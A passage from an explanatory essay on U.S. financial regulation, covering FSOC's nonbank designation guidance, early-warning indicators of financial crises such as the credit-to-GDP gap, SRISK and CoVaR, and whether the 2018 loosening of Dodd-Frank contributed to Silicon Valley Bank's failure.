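| Damage to the economy that counts as a threat | Significant | Severe | Substantial impairment of finance's support for the economy | Severe |

The 2012 version began with a numerical screen, which a firm met if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other criteria, such as leverage of 15 or more. The 2019 version dropped the screen and made designation a last resort. In May 2019, while that version was still a draft, the former Fed chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen and the former Treasury secretaries Timothy Geithner and Jack Lew warned in a joint letter that the changes would make it impossible to stop risk from building up in large firms outside banking. Yellen later became Treasury secretary and was chairing FSOC when it removed the 2019 hurdles in November 2023. FSOC did not designate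 any firm under the 2019 or 2023 version.

The council voted unanimously on March 25, 2026 to propose restoring most of the hurdles. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) says the proposal generally returns to the structure and substance of the 2019 guidance. It would likely set a "very high" bar for designating nonbanks, as American Banker's headline puts it (*FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*).

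The likelihood test is less strict than MetLife's supporters wanted. FSOC would not have to show that a firm was reasonably likely to fall into distress. It would judge the firm's vulnerability assuming a weak economy and stress across the industry, which partly answers the objection about calm years. But its estimate of the likelihood of distress would feed into the cost-benefit analysis, where it could decide the outcome.

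Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and the label would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100 each year, the label prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage a year and is worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is only $250 million a year, and FSOC should not label the firm. Large financial firms fail so rarely that nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart. The proposal allows for ranges and for benefits that FSOC cannot quantify, which would leave FSOC room for judgment but also give a firm's lawyers more to challenge.

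The proposal also adds an off-ramp, in which FSOC would tell the firm and its regulators after Stage 1 what they could do to remove the danger. FSOC would generally expect them to do it within 180 days, and could drop the case if they succeeded. This might produce the kind of change GE Capital made without FSOC having to impose the label. But General Electric needed 14 months from announcing its sales to losing the label, so 180 days is probably enough only for smaller changes.

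FSOC would gain one new tool for the activities approach. It could formally notify an agency of a risk and ask for a written reply with a plan and timetable by a set date. The agency would still decide what to do.

FSOC would also consider whether burdensome regulation could endanger financial stability by holding back economic growth. This concern has some merit, since a weak economy produces more bad loans. But rapid growth in lending looked like a strength in 2005, and a council that has to protect growth will find it harder to slow a boom.

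FSOC acknowledges in its own economic analysis that the proposal's main drawback is possible delay. Trying an activities-based approach first and calculating costs and benefits may slow action against a threat that designation would handle better. The council thinks the benefits justify this, because targeted rules would reduce risk more and firms would face fewer unnecessary costs. It does not estimate the size of the benefits or the drawback.

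The public had until May 14 to comment, according to the Federal Register (2026). Staff presented the comments at the council's July 15 meeting, when the council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The council also heard from FSOC's working group on AI at that meeting. The official account of the next meeting, on September 29, does not mention the guidance. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 guidance is still formally in force, though the council has voted unanimously to propose replacing it.

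### A committee that did not meet

FSOC has a committee for designations, and the committee's charter requires it to meet every quarter. That would have been about 18 meetings between December 2019 and July 2024, the period covered by CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), but the committee did not meet once. CIGFO is a council of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the agencies that make up FSOC.

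FSOC explained that the committee had not met because no company had come up for designation. Two other committees, which meet regularly, were identifying and monitoring threats. The auditors said the missed meetings were a concern but accepted that FSOC could fulfil its duties under section 113 without them. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

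The explanation is reasonable if the committee's only job is to process candidates that others have found. But the auditors based their conclusion largely on interviews with FSOC officials and a questionnaire completed by its member agencies, so FSOC and its members were partly assessing themselves. CIGFO also declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats, because FSOC was about to replace it. The audit therefore does not show whether FSOC found no candidates because there were none or because it did not look hard enough.

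## Can a financial crisis be seen coming?

A body like FSOC can act early only if something measurable changes before a crisis. Many people who have fought a crisis doubt that anything does. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) quotes the former Treasury secretaries Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who both said that nobody can reliably predict crises. Economists have still looked for early-warning indicators, which are measurements meant to signal, months or years ahead, that a crisis has become more likely. They have mostly studied how much households and businesses owe, and since 2010 international guidance has linked banks' capital to this debt.

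### The credit gap and the buffer

Private debt tends to grow faster than the economy as a country's financial system develops, so a high level means little by itself. The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far debt has run ahead of its own trend:

credit-to-GDP gap = (private credit ÷ GDP × 100) − long-term trend of that ratio

Private credit means everything that households and non-financial businesses have borrowed, from banks or anyone else. The trend is a smooth line through the past ratios, fitted with a standard statistical tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which balances closeness to the data against smoothness. For ordinary business cycles, economists usually give smoothness a weight of 1,600. The credit gap uses 400,000, so its trend changes very slowly. The trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

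The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts the gap into a suggested countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that banks must hold when credit is growing fast and may use up when it contracts. The suggestion is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets from 10 points upward. In between it rises in a straight line:

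buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The guidance gives British figures for the years around the crisis:

| Quarter | Credit, £ billion | GDP, £ billion | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 Q4 | 1,370 | 1,140 | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 1,488 | 1,187 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 1,708 | 1,271 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 1,838 | 1,306 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
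| 2009 Q1 | 2,459 | 1,436 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

In early 2006 the gap was 6.2 points, 4.2 above the lower threshold, so the buffer would have been 2.5 × 4.2 ÷ 8, or about 1.3 percent of risk-weighted assets. For the earlier bank, with $520 billion of those assets, that is about $7 billion, compared with $13 billion for the full 2.5 percent buffer.

The suggested buffer reached its maximum in the third quarter of 2006, a year before the British crisis began. But banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, so they might have raised the last of the capital only as the crisis began. In early 2009 (the final row), the gap was still widening, partly because GDP was falling, and the formula gave the full buffer when banks most needed to use it up. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore treats the formula as a starting point and tells authorities to release the buffer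 promptly on their own judgement.

The committee also considered bank profits, loan losses, interest rates on corporate bonds, and property and share prices, but found the credit gap the best single guide. In the year before nine very severe crises, including the American and British ones of 2007, the gap averaged 17 points. However, the committee chose its thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises, including these, so we can't judge from the good fit how well they would work in the next one.

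### What the prediction studies found

The idea predates the rule. Borio and Lowe proposed indicators of banking distress in *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2002), and that year they also showed that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had tended to precede banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. When the next crisis came, Borio and Drehmann tested such indicators on data not used to build them. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited* (2009), they called the indicators fairly successful for several banking systems then in distress, including the American one, but found that banks' foreign lending made the signals harder to calibrate.

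In a 2012 study of 14 rich countries since 1870, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested whether the growth of bank lending over the previous five years predicted a crisis. The average chance of a crisis in any year was just under 4 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in lending growth, about 7 percentage points a year, raised that chance by 2.8 percentage points. If you picked one crisis year and one quiet year at random, their model would rate the crisis year as riskier about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When they forecast the years after 1983 using only earlier data, the figure was 65 percent, which is better than chance but not by a lot.

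Greenwood and colleagues repeated this analysis on newer data and got virtually the same modest result. They then looked for years in which credit and asset prices had both surged. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and contain 50 crises. A country is in the "red zone" for households if its three-year growth in household debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of the sample and its three-year growth in house prices is in the top third. The red zone for businesses uses business debt and share prices instead. In normal times the chance of a crisis within three years is about 7 percent.

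| Alarm | Crises it preceded | Alarms with a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 48% | 37% |
| Either red zone | 64% | 36% |
| Both at once | 16% | 79% |
| Either zone, with looser thresholds | 82% | 20% |

Every row is a trade-off, because looser thresholds catch more crises but also produce more false alarms. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Taking into account the share of other countries in the red zone, Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the American risk rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006.

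The percentages rest on fewer independent events than they seem to. Red-zone years come in streaks, so Denmark's years in the zone from 2005 to 2007 count as three correct alarms for one crisis in 2008. Many of the other correct alarms come from the same worldwide boom. The results do hold up when the thresholds are set using only past data, or when the data end before 2008, which is a fair answer to the main objection to such studies, that they rely on hindsight.

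### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a crisis begins in 3 percent of country-years. An indicator gives an alarm before 75 percent of the crises, and also in 20 percent of quiet years. Forty countries over fifty years make 2,000 country-years:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 388 | 433 |
| No alarm | 15 | 1,552 | 1,567 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

Only 45 of the 433 alarms are right, or about one in ten. Quiet years outnumber crisis years by 32 to 1, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are crises. For half the alarms to be right, the indicator would have to catch the same crises while raising false alarms in only about 2.3 percent of quiet years.

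This happens with real models too. *Banking crises and recessions*, a paper published by the Bank of England, reports that up to 90 percent of its model's predictions of a banking crisis between 1981 and 2005 were wrong, but still describes the model as useful to policymakers. The red-zone alarms are right more often, partly because they are rarer and partly because a crisis at any time in the following three years counts as a correct prediction.

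An alarm that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the example, the chance of a crisis is 10 percent after an alarm and 1 percent without one. A doctor who learned that one patient was ten times as likely as another to have a heart attack would not ignore the risk just because a heart attack was still unlikely, but she would probably not operate straight away.

### What a weak signal can justify

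Whether to act depends on how much a crisis costs, how much of that cost the action prevents, and how much the action costs if no crisis is coming. Greenwood and colleagues put the cost of a crisis at 150 percent of a year's GDP, because output usually doesn't return to its old path. In their example, the authorities raise banks' capital requirements sharply, which makes a crisis 30 percent less severe if one is coming and lowers GDP by 1 percent for two years if not.

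With these figures, even the one-in-ten alarm is worth acting on. The expected benefit is 10.4 percent of 45, or 4.7 percent of GDP, and the expected cost is 89.6 percent of 2, or 1.8 percent. The benefit would still equal the cost if the action made a crisis only 11.5 percent less severe. In the fuller calculation by Greenwood and colleagues, the best alarm to act on detects 68 percent of crises, and 31 percent of its warnings are correct, which is close to the red zones' performance.

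The weak point is the 30 percent figure. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much such measures help or cost. They find that economies grew at a fairly normal rate after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little economic harm. But this mostly shows how economies do after a boom that ends without a crisis, not what they would have lost if the authorities had stepped in each time.

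A weak signal therefore better justifies small steps that are easy to reverse, such as collecting more data, running a harsher stress test or adding a little to the buffer. Greenwood and colleagues similarly suggest mild measures at the looser thresholds and stronger ones in the red zone.

### Reading risk from share prices

Economists have also tried to estimate systemic risk from share prices, which change every second and are available for each large bank, whereas debt statistics appear only every quarter and describe whole countries. The two best-known measures are SRISK and CoVaR.

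SRISK, developed by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle, estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a market crash, usually a 40 percent fall in share prices over six months. It assumes that the firm needs capital equal to 8 percent of its assets:

SRISK = 8% × debts − 92% × market value of shares × (1 − expected fall in those shares)

Suppose a bank has $900 billion of debts. In a boom its shares are worth $140 billion, and recent trading suggests they would fall by 40 percent in a crash. SRISK is then minus $5 billion, which means the bank has a small surplus. A year later, bad news has cut the value of the shares to $60 billion and made them more volatile, which raises the estimated fall in a crash to 60 percent. SRISK is now $50 billion, although the bank's debts have not changed.

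CoVaR, developed by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, builds on value at risk, the loss that a firm or market exceeds only rarely, for example in one week out of 20. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular firm is in distress. Suppose the system's value at risk is 4 percent when a bank is having a normal week and 9 percent when the bank is in distress. The difference of 5 percentage points estimates how strongly the bank's distress is linked to trouble in the system. The same shock may be hitting both, so the difference does not show that the bank causes the trouble.

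Both measures tend to rise late because they depend on what investors currently believe, and in a boom investors believe that banks are safe. A surge in share prices counts as a warning in the red zones but as extra capital in SRISK.

Their inventors have partial answers. Brownlees and Engle reported that SRISK placed Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the most dangerous American firms as early as the start of 2005. Such a ranking can help supervisors decide where to look first, even if SRISK understates the overall risk. Adrian and Brunnermeier built a forward-looking version of CoVaR from slower-moving facts such as leverage and reliance on short-term debt. They found that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of what CoVaR showed during the crisis, which is an improvement, but one that comes from returning to balance-sheet data.

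Danielsson thinks the search for a "riskometer", a device that measures the true level of risk, is futile. Nobody can observe risk directly, the many models that infer it disagree, and nobody can tell beforehand which one is right. Because the data contain so few crises, the models' estimates of disasters depend largely on assumptions. He would not trust a forecast of systemic risk beyond its first significant digit.

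He also argues that the largest dangers come from how market participants react to one another. If rules make every bank respond to measured risk in the same way, the banks will all sell at once, and the measurement will help cause the crash. His remedy is to let institutions differ more, with lighter rules for new kinds of firms, so that some can buy when others have to sell. The diagnosis is convincing and matches the fire sales of 2008. The remedy is riskier than it sounds, since the lightly regulated firms of 2007 also had new business models and made much the same bet as the banks.

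Danielsson's criticism also applies much more strongly to SRISK and CoVaR than to the credit gap. SRISK and CoVaR rely on market prices, which look calm while a boom builds, whereas the credit gap tracks debt, which visibly grows. He notes that periods of low perceived risk are usually good for economic growth, except when credit has grown too much.

### Does the credit gap work in real time?

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, two Federal Reserve economists, argued in 2011 that the gap was unreliable at the time authorities had to act on it. The estimated trend changes as later data arrive, and in American data the revisions were often as large as the gap itself. A regulator might have raised capital requirements because of a gap that later disappeared.

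In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but say that some mistake its purpose. The gap has to warn of crises using the data available at the time, even if a historian would calculate a different figure twenty years later. The committee's tests calculated each quarter's trend without later observations. This is a good answer to the complaint about revised trends, but it doesn't address errors in the original credit and GDP figures.

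There may be better warning signs than the filtered credit gap. *Measuring the Credit Gap* (Hamilton and Leff, 2020) found that growth in the credit-to-GDP ratio over five years predicts crises more reliably, and anyone can calculate it by subtraction. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann) found useful signals in household debt and in debts owed abroad or in foreign currency. *When to Lean Against the Wind?* (Richter, Schularick and Wachtel, 2018) examined credit booms in 17 countries over nearly 150 years. Booms were much more likely to end in a banking crisis if house prices also soared and banks' loans outgrew their deposits, both of which policymakers could have seen at the time.

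Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel found stronger evidence that crises are hard to predict. They tested whether more than sixty possible causes of the 2008 crisis, all measured in 2006 or earlier, could explain which of 107 countries suffered most. Most of the commonly cited causes, including rising asset prices, explained very little. They argued that if a model cannot explain where a crisis struck, even in hindsight, there is little reason to trust its predictions of when one will occur.

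They measured suffering by falls in GDP, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings, and a country can do badly on all of these because its customers abroad stopped buying, without having a banking crisis of its own. But the credit gap missed real banking crises as well. In the year before the crisis, Germany's gap was about minus 11 points and Switzerland's was 1. Their banks lost money on other countries' mortgages, which a national indicator cannot detect and a global one can only partly make up for. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the other countries were in it, and Greenwood and colleagues estimate that this alone put Germany's risk at 37 percent.

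### The record since 2016

The red-zone data end in 2016, so later events are a fairer test. The Bank for International Settlements put China's credit gap at about 30 points in early 2016, three times the level that calls for the full buffer. No nationwide banking panic followed, although many Chinese property developers have defaulted since 2021. It is hard to say whether the gap was a false alarm or state control of the banks prevented a crisis.

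In 2020 the credit-to-GDP gap jumped in many countries because the pandemic shrank GDP. The Basel Committee had warned ten years earlier against following the formula in that situation. No measure of household or business debt could have predicted the rush for cash that March.

In the spring of 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and two other sizeable American banks failed within two months, and Credit Suisse had to be taken over. The credit gap gave no useful warning of the American failures. Private debt in the United States had been falling relative to GDP since 2020, while the danger came from rising interest rates and from depositors who could withdraw their money at once. The indicators are meant to predict systemic crises, and their defenders can fairly say that government guarantees kept this from becoming one. On that view, the lack of a warning was correct, but it was not much use to supervisors.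 And if a missing warning counts as correct whenever a rescue prevents a crisis, the indicators would be difficult to prove wrong.

### Did authorities act?

The Federal Reserve has had the power to impose a countercyclical buffer since 2016 and has never set it above zero. In March 2019 its board voted 4 to 1 to leave it there. Lael Brainard, who dissented, wanted banks to build up capital while profits were high and business debt was growing. The majority thought the risks were not far enough above normal and that large banks already had plenty of capital. When the pandemic began a year later, the Fed had no buffer to release.

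European countries have used it much more. The European Central Bank (2019) describes their method as "guided discretion", in which authorities start from risk indicators and then apply judgement. By early 2020 Sweden and Norway had set it at 2.5 percent and Britain at 1 percent, and Germany had announced a first increase, to 0.25 percent. When the pandemic began, Sweden and Britain cut it to zero within days, Norway cut it to 1 percent, and Germany cancelled its increase.

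This is some evidence that authorities will act before a crisis, but not that they were following the credit gap. When Britain raised the buffer in 2018, its gap was far below zero. The long boom before 2008 had raised the trend to about 150 percent of GDP by mid-2009, and the trend changes so slowly that new borrowing could grow for years while the gap stayed negative. British officials looked at other indicators instead. If they had applied the formula mechanically, they would have done nothing for most of the decade.

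Several countries have since stopped trying to time the buffer so exactly. The Bank of England decided in 2019 that banks should have a 2 percent buffer even when risks look ordinary, and the requirement reached that level in July 2023. The Netherlands and Sweden have adopted similar policies. A buffer already in place can help in a crisis that no indicator predicted, such as a pandemic, but banks also bear the cost of holding it in quiet years.

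## Why were the rules loosened, and did that cause Silicon Valley Bank's failure?

In May 2018, less than eight years after passing Dodd-Frank, Congress loosened it. The original act had set stricter capital, liquidity, stress-test and living-will standards for every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion.

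Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was in that middle group. It had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and people have argued ever since about whether the older rules would have saved it.

### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of the act argued that a regional bank with $60 billion in assets has little in common with JPMorgan Chase, which then had about $2.6 trillion. Compliance also costs smaller banks more relative to their size. If stress tests and living wills cost $50 million a year, that is 0.08 percent of the regional bank's assets and 0.002 percent of JPMorgan's. Rules meant to restrain the largest banks could therefore help them take business from smaller ones.

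The act passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. Even Barney Frank, who gave Dodd-Frank half its name, thought $50 billion was too low. (Frank was by then on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB.)

A fixed dollar threshold also catches more banks as the economy grows. But the American economy grew by about 37 percent in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified raising the threshold only to about $69 billion. The rest of the increase depended on a judgement that a bank with $100 billion or $200 billion in assets could fail without endangering the financial system.

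In October 2019 the Fed adopted "tailoring" rules that sorted large banks into four categories by size and by indicators such as business abroad and reliance on short-term funding from investors. Category I contains the globally important banks, and Category IV contains most of those with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's head of supervision, argued that rules should match a bank's risks, and that size alone measures those risks poorly. Lael Brainard voted against the rules because she thought they went further than the act required and weakened core safeguards.

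The Federal Reserve compared the two sets of rules in its April 2023 review of the failure:

| | SVB under the older rules | SVB in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed's stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years, starting in 2024 |
| Bank's own stress test of its capital | Twice a year | None |
| Bank's own liquidity test | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | In full | Not yet |
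| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Reduce capital | Bank may leave them out |
| Living will for the parent company | Yes | No |

Regulators chose some of these changes themselves. In *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, bankregblog explains that before 2019, the full liquidity coverage ratio applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. The 2018 act did not change the foreign exposure limit, but the agencies dropped it in 2019. SVB exceeded the old limit in 2020.

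### How the bank failed

SVB's customers were mostly technology and life science companies. When interest rates were near zero, investors put large sums into such companies, which deposited the money at SVB. Deposits grew from about $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later. About 94 percent of this money was uninsured, because most of it was in accounts far above the FDIC's $250,000 limit.

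The bank could not find enough borrowers for all that money, so it bought bonds, mainly government-backed mortgage securities. The bonds had almost no risk of default, but many would not repay the bank for ten years or more.

The Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 percent by February 2023. A ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year on $100 is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay $4, because buyers won't pay full price for the lower income. At the end of 2022, SVB had paper losses of $2.5 billion on the bonds it labelled available for sale and another $15.2 billion on those it said it would hold until repayment. Its common equity, as regulators counted it, was $13.7 billion.

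Meanwhile, investors were giving technology companies less money, and the companies were spending what they had. Deposits fell to $173 billion by the end of 2022, and the bank needed cash.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review describes SVB's last three days. On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Together that was about 85 percent of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Fed, and it did not have the right collateral in place. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday.

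On Sunday the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC promised that all depositors would get all their money back, including uninsured deposits. The law allows this only if the usual, cheaper way of closing a bank would threaten the financial system, so the authorities were treating the bank as systemic after having judged that it needed lighter rules. Shareholders lost their entire investment. The Fed also offered to lend to other banks for up to a year against the full face value of their bonds, so that they would not have to sell at a loss. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's summary quoted by beSpacific.

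### Would the older rules have saved it?

The Fed's main evidence is the liquidity coverage ratio. It calculates that SVB's ratio would have been 91 percent in December 2022, below the 100 percent minimum, with a shortfall of $8 billion in liquid assets. In February 2023 the ratio would have been 83 percent and the shortfall $14 billion. The Fed adds that SVB might have managed its money differently if the rule had applied.

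That shortfall is real but small next to a run of more than $140 billion. The blog Jabberwocking also questions how much the 9 percent gap explains. The rule's assumptions were also far too mild for this bank. In the earlier example, businesses withdraw 40 percent of their deposits in a month, while SVB's customers tried to withdraw 85 percent in two days. Federal Financial Analytics (2023) noted that the ratio would not have fallen into a high-risk range, because of how it treats uninsured deposits. Credit Suisse reported a ratio of 144 percent for the end of 2022 and still needed a rescue in the month SVB failed.

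The shortfall also depends on SVB's foreign exposure, which is the only reason the bank would have faced the full rule. Other banks of its size had to meet a version set at about 70 percent, and the Fed found that SVB met a 70 percent version throughout its last year. The Fed also conceded that the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the full rule.

The older capital rules would have made SVB count its paper losses on bonds available for sale. This would have cut its common equity by $1.9 billion after tax and its capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, which is still comfortable. The much larger losses on its other bonds would not have counted. If the bank had counted them too, at the same tax rate, its ratio would have been about 0.5 percent. The older rules would have covered only about a seventh of the total loss. They might also have encouraged SVB to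 move more bonds into the exempt category, as other banks have done under such rules.

Earlier stress tests would probably not have exposed the problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that interest rates on government bonds fell in the Fed's harshest 2022 scenario too. The bank's own tests, which the older rules required, could have included rising rates, but the same managers would have designed them.

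The better argument for the older rules is that they would have changed the bank before March 2023. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, and by the Fed's estimates the ratio was 84 percent in August 2022 and 73 percent in September. Customers, investors and supervisors would have seen a clear breach six months before the run. However, supervisors knew of another breach. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity test, which violated the Fed's rules, and both the bank and its supervisors described this as an "operational" shortfall.

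So the older rules would probably have made SVB somewhat stronger, but they are unlikely to have saved a bank with those bonds and those depositors. Better Markets (2023), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, says instead that deregulation caused the failure. It argues in part that regulators let SVB sell its protection against rising rates by weakening the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. This part of its argument is weak, because the rule never required banks to buy such protection.

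### Managers, supervisors and accountants

The managers' mistakes were basic. SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it changed its model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which brought the measured risk back within the limit without reducing the actual risk. It also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose, to help short-term profits. Senior managers' pay depended on earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

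The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but thinks the Fed should have blamed inflation and its interest rate increases instead of the 2018 reform. The rate increases did set off Silicon Valley Bank's losses, but every American bank faced the same increases and most survived.

Supervisors had seen much of what was wrong. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet examiners rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 and first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth and complexity.

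The loosening did affect how SVB was supervised. In July 2018 the Fed raised the size at which a bank came under its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion. It estimates that this delayed tougher supervision of SVB by at least three years. In the meantime about eight people supervised the bank, and the hours they scheduled for it fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020. A team of 20 took over in 2021, but its members hesitated to contradict the good ratings they had inherited, which were only months old.

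Staff also told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing a bank. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement with SVB on its technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls these conclusions about a change in attitude the most interesting in the review and the most nebulous. The Fed found no written policy behind the change, and staff who supervised a bank that has just failed have a reason to blame their bosses. But the dropped agreement is a specific example, and the long delay in 2022 is what one would expect if the staff were right. The change in attitude seems a more plausible link between the loosening and the failure than the missing liquidity rule.

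Accounting rules made the losses easier to ignore. A bank that says it will hold a bond to maturity may keep it in its accounts at the original cost, because it will get all its money back if it does hold the bond. This is reasonable for a bank whose depositors stay, but at SVB it kept $15.2 billion of losses out of both profits and capital.

### Everyone could see the losses

Those losses were public. SVB reported the market value of its bonds in the notes to its accounts every quarter, and its share price fell by about two-thirds in 2022. In January 2023, the investor William Martin pointed out publicly that the losses were about as large as the bank's equity.

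The Fed could also see the paper losses on bonds. Its committees discussed them in September and October 2022, according to the *Additional Topics* chapter of the Fed's review. On February 14, 2023, three and a half weeks before the failure, staff gave the Fed's board a presentation on rising interest rates that named SVB as an example of a large bank with serious safety problems. The presentation did not suggest that the danger was immediate.

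The figures failed to cause alarm partly because they had two reasonable readings. If the depositors stayed, the bank would slowly earn back its losses as the bonds matured. If they left, it was close to insolvent. Which reading was right depended on the depositors, and supervisors had poor information about them. A standard measure of stable funding excluded only certain kinds of deposits and made SVB's deposits look comparatively safe. It did not show that thousands of companies shared a small number of investors who talked to one another and could tell them all to withdraw their money on the same morning.

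Better disclosure could have helped with this second problem but would have done little about the first, and publishing a bank's weakness can itself start a run. Even when the information is good, someone must also be required to act on it by a certain date. Supervisors had no deadline for getting SVB to fix its 31 problems, and each month of waiting looked sensible because the evidence was still improving.

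### Why rules erode

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, predicted in his 2012 article *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that many of the new rules would weaken. He described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and relaxes as markets return to normal. He built on the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

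Suppose a rule costs 25 banks $80 million a year each ($2 billion in total) and saves 130 million households $30 a year each in expected losses from crises ($3.9 billion in total). The rule is worth having, but any one of the banks would gladly spend $5 million on lobbyists to remove it, while hardly any household would spend an afternoon defending it. For a while after a crash, millions of people are angry and politicians can win votes by taking up their cause. Then the public loses interest, while the banks' lobbyists keep working on details that few outsiders follow.

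Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold and said that banks like his did not present systemic risks. More recently, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* (Wolak, 2026) reports that these groups asked regulators to change how capital rules treat the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee, and to delay the new Basel rules until at least 2028. Lobbyists can be right, and regulators often need to hear from the firms that must follow a rule, but they rarely hear as much from anyone else.

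People also give less weight to a crisis as it recedes into the past. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock returns were less willing to invest in shares, and that recent years influenced them more than distant ones. The study covered households, but legislators and bank examiners may well behave the same way. Successful rules make this worse because they produce quiet years in which the rules look unnecessary.

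Loosening a rule sometimes corrects a mistake. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators write bad financial laws in the panic after a crisis, and that such laws should expire after a few years unless Congress renews them. Coffee objects that the laws would come up for renewal when the public had stopped paying attention, giving the industry its best chance to defeat them. Both have a point about the 2018 act. The $50 billion threshold was probably a mistake, but raising it to $250 billion went well beyond correcting it.

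The sine curve theory is also loose, because it doesn't predict when the next turn will come, so almost any sequence of tightening and loosening fits it. Still, it describes the years after SVB fairly well. In July 2023 regulators proposed much higher capital requirements, which they had begun preparing before the failure. By March 2026 they had withdrawn the proposal. The rescue may have shortened the reaction to the failure, since no depositor lost money.

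### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

Regulators loosened the leverage ratio for the largest American banks in late 2025. Until then, the parent company of a globally important bank needed Tier 1 capital of 5 percent of its total exposure. It now needs 3 percent plus half its surcharge, as in the Basel agreement. For the earlier bank, with $1,100 billion of exposure and a 1.5 percent surcharge, the requirement drops from $55 billion to about $41 billion.

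The bank can pay out only part of the difference. It has $8 billion of its Tier 1 capital in bonds, so the old leverage rule required $47 billion of common equity and the new one requires $33.3 billion. But the risk-weighted rule, with the fixed buffer, still requires $44.2 billion, so the change frees only $2.8 billion. This is why regulators expect the requirement for parent companies to fall by less than 2 percent overall. Markets Media reports that the reductions are larger for the banks these companies own, though limits on the parent generally keep that money from reaching shareholders. The rule took effect on April 1, 2026.

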